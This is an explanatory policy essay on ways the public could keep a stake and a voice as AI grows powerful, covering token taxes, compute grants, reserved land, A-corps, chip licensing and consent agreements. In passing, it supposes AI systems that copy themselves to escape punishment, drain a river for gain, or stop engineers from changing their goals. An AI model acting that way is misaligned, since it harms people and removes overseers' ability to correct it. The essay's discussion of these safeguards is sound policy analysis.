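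Irwin and colleagues define a token tax as a surcharge on AI model output at the point of sale. At 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Countries could collect the tax where people use AI, even if the data center is abroad. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens, charge a standard rate if they couldn't verify it, and inspect the model's inner workings if that failed too. Irwin and colleagues discuss several objections, including that the tax might slow innovation and that countries with powerful AI industries might block it. People who run models on their own computers would be hard to tax.

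The tax would apply only to final consumption, so that it didn't discourage companies from using AI to produce other things. This makes sense while people are the main consumers, and Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to that period. If people bought only 1% of AI's output and the rest went to robot factories and other AI systems, a 10% tax would raise only 0.1% of the value of that output. The revenue would go to the government, so people would have a stake only if the government spent it on them.

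Grants of computing would bypass the government's budget. Futurism mentions Sam Altman's "universal basic compute," which would give free access to people who can't afford AI tools. The equal token shares he described to Theo Von would be much larger, together amounting to 40% of all tokens. A grant's future value would depend heavily on whether it is a fixed number of tokens or a share of the total. If the cost of a token fell tenfold every year, a fixed number of tokens worth $1,000 today would be worth 10 cents after four years, while a share would grow with the industry.

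However, a share of computing is only as secure as people's access to the computers. The company that runs them could slow the service down, reserve its best models for itself or stop honoring the grants. Governments could require the company to honor the grants as long as they could still inspect its data centers. And unlike the people in the example with 100 acres, recipients might not find anyone willing to trade land for their tokens if AI's owners already had plenty of computing.

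### Reserved land and AI's legal status

A law could protect habitat directly by reserving land that nobody may use for computing. New York's constitution has protected the state's Forest Preserve in a similar way since the 1890s, requiring that the land, now nearly 3 million acres, be "forever kept as wild forest lands." Amending this rule requires approval by two successively elected legislatures and then by the voters. In 2013, voters approved an amendment that let a mining company use 200 acres in exchange for other land.

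A similar reserve for farming and drinking water would give people a stake in habitat, and requiring a vote for any exception would also give them a voice. AI's owners would give up whatever else they could have done with the land. New York's rule has lasted partly because the state obeys its courts and few companies have stood to gain enormously from the forest.

Some states have limited the legal status of AI instead. Idaho and Utah enacted laws against granting AI legal personhood, in 2022 and 2024 respectively. Ohio legislators introduced a stricter bill, House Bill 469, in September 2025. It would prohibit AI systems from owning land, financial accounts or other property, and would attribute any assets associated with an AI to the people or organizations responsible for it.

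A ban on AI land ownership might stop an AI from accumulating land in its own name, but it wouldn't stop a company from buying the same land on its AI's advice, so it doesn't guarantee other people a stake or a voice. If AI came to make all of the company's decisions, human ownership of the land might be largely nominal.

*How to Count AIs* proposes almost the opposite, a legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. People would own it, but AI systems would run it. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Every official act would need a secure digital certificate linking it to the corporation and its owners. Because AI systems need money, energy and especially compute to achieve their goals, a court could deter them by threatening to take these away.

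The certificates would solve the problem of punishing an AI that can copy itself and disappear. But seizing assets deters only those who have enough to lose. If an A-corp had assets worth 100 and could gain 150 by illegally draining a river, it might do so even if it was certain to lose everything. The court would also have to be able to stop the pumping, because a fine would not replace the water a farmer needs.

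A-corps wouldn't give ordinary people a share of anything, but they could help enforce other rules. For example, a legislature could let A-corps own computers but not farmland, and threaten to seize their computers if they broke the rule. The threat would work only while people or trustworthy AI systems could physically take control of the hardware.

### Public control of chips and power

Governments could own the power supply or put conditions on its use. In Nebraska, publicly or cooperatively owned utilities serve every electricity customer, and voters elect the boards of several of them. This gives people a more direct voice than they have with a private utility, but they may not use it to limit computing. In 2022 the elected board in Omaha postponed its plan to stop burning coal at a plant in the north of the city, while new data centers were adding to demand.

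Chips could give the public a similar voice. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, described chips that would stop working unless someone regularly renewed their license. If an elected authority controlled the renewals, the public could limit how much computing an AI used. If a president or a company controlled them, either would gain enormous power and the public would still have no say.

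Rules like the one in Texas that lets utilities disconnect large data centers in an emergency are a small burden on the owners in a normal year. Permanent limits on chips would be a much larger burden, because they would slow down AI and might help foreign competitors. Either would give people leverage only until an AI could make its own chips and generate its own electricity.

### Consent before building

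In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The statement calls for a voice while people would still have most of their leverage. But it isn't legally binding, and signing it doesn't commit a government to a ban. It also doesn't define public buy-in. A majority in an American referendum would leave out more than 95% of the world's people, who share the same climate. And a single vote to go ahead might not give people any say over how much land the system used later, unless they attached enforceable conditions.

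A much less demanding agreement followed on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would choose someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding," according to NDTV Profit.

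An honest auditor could tell the public about dangers that a company would rather hide. But these commitments cover how companies supervise themselves, and they don't give people a vote on building superintelligence or a share of what it produces. A company that withdrew from them would risk its reputation and perhaps its relationship with the president. A law requiring a vote before anyone builds superintelligence could impose real penalties, but it would need to apply in every country capable of building it.

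### Why it matters when people act

| Proposal | What people would get | Who would enforce it | Cost to the AI or its owners | If AI no longer needed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about human preferences | A stake if the AI learns correctly, and a voice while it is unsure | The AI's own goals | Delays while it asks | The stake could last, but the voice would fade |
| Human control ranked first | A voice for whoever the AI asks | The AI's own goals | Any plan that person vetoes | Could last if successors keep the ranking |
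| Public wealth fund | A stake and an indirect voice | Governments and courts | Half of the stock under Sanders's bill | Would depend on AI obeying the law |
| Token tax | A stake, if governments spend the money on people | Tax agencies and cloud companies | A percentage of sales to consumers | Would raise very little |
| Compute grants | A stake in computing | Governments with access to data centers | 40% of tokens under Altman's idea | Would depend on whoever ran the computers |
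| Reserved land | A stake in habitat, and a voice if exceptions need a vote | Courts and police | Other uses of the land | Would depend on AI obeying the law |
| Ban on AI owning property | Neither directly | Courts | Having to work through human owners | Owners might control little in practice |
| A-corps | Neither directly, but a way to punish violations | Courts | Assets that a court could seize | Would fail if courts couldn't seize them |
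| Public control of chips and power | A voice | Governments and utilities | Interruptions and slower growth | Would end when AI built its own |
| Consent before building | A voice before construction | Nobody at present | Delay, or no superintelligence | Could only influence what people had built |

Engineers would have to give an AI the right priorities before it became able to stop them from changing its goals. A legislature would have to reserve land while courts could still remove a trespasser. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass token taxes in advance, because a government that no longer needed workers might have little reason to support them.

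Early rules are also easier to agree on because, like the guaranteed fifth of the land, they require little sacrifice at first. AI companies use so little farmland today that a promise to leave most of it alone would hardly affect their plans. They would have much more reason to oppose that promise once they wanted the land.

But people who act too early may choose badly. They might guarantee a number of tokens that soon becomes worthless, or protect farmland that climate change later makes useless. They could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a share instead of an amount, and by requiring a public vote to change which land is protected. The vote would have to stay hard to bypass even when somebody could gain a lot from the change.

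Alaska's voters added the Permanent Fund to their constitution in November 1976, seven months before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, so hardly anyone had to give up money they were already receiving. Legislators created the dividend a few years later, once the oil money was coming in, but only by ordinary law, and the governor was able to cut it in half.
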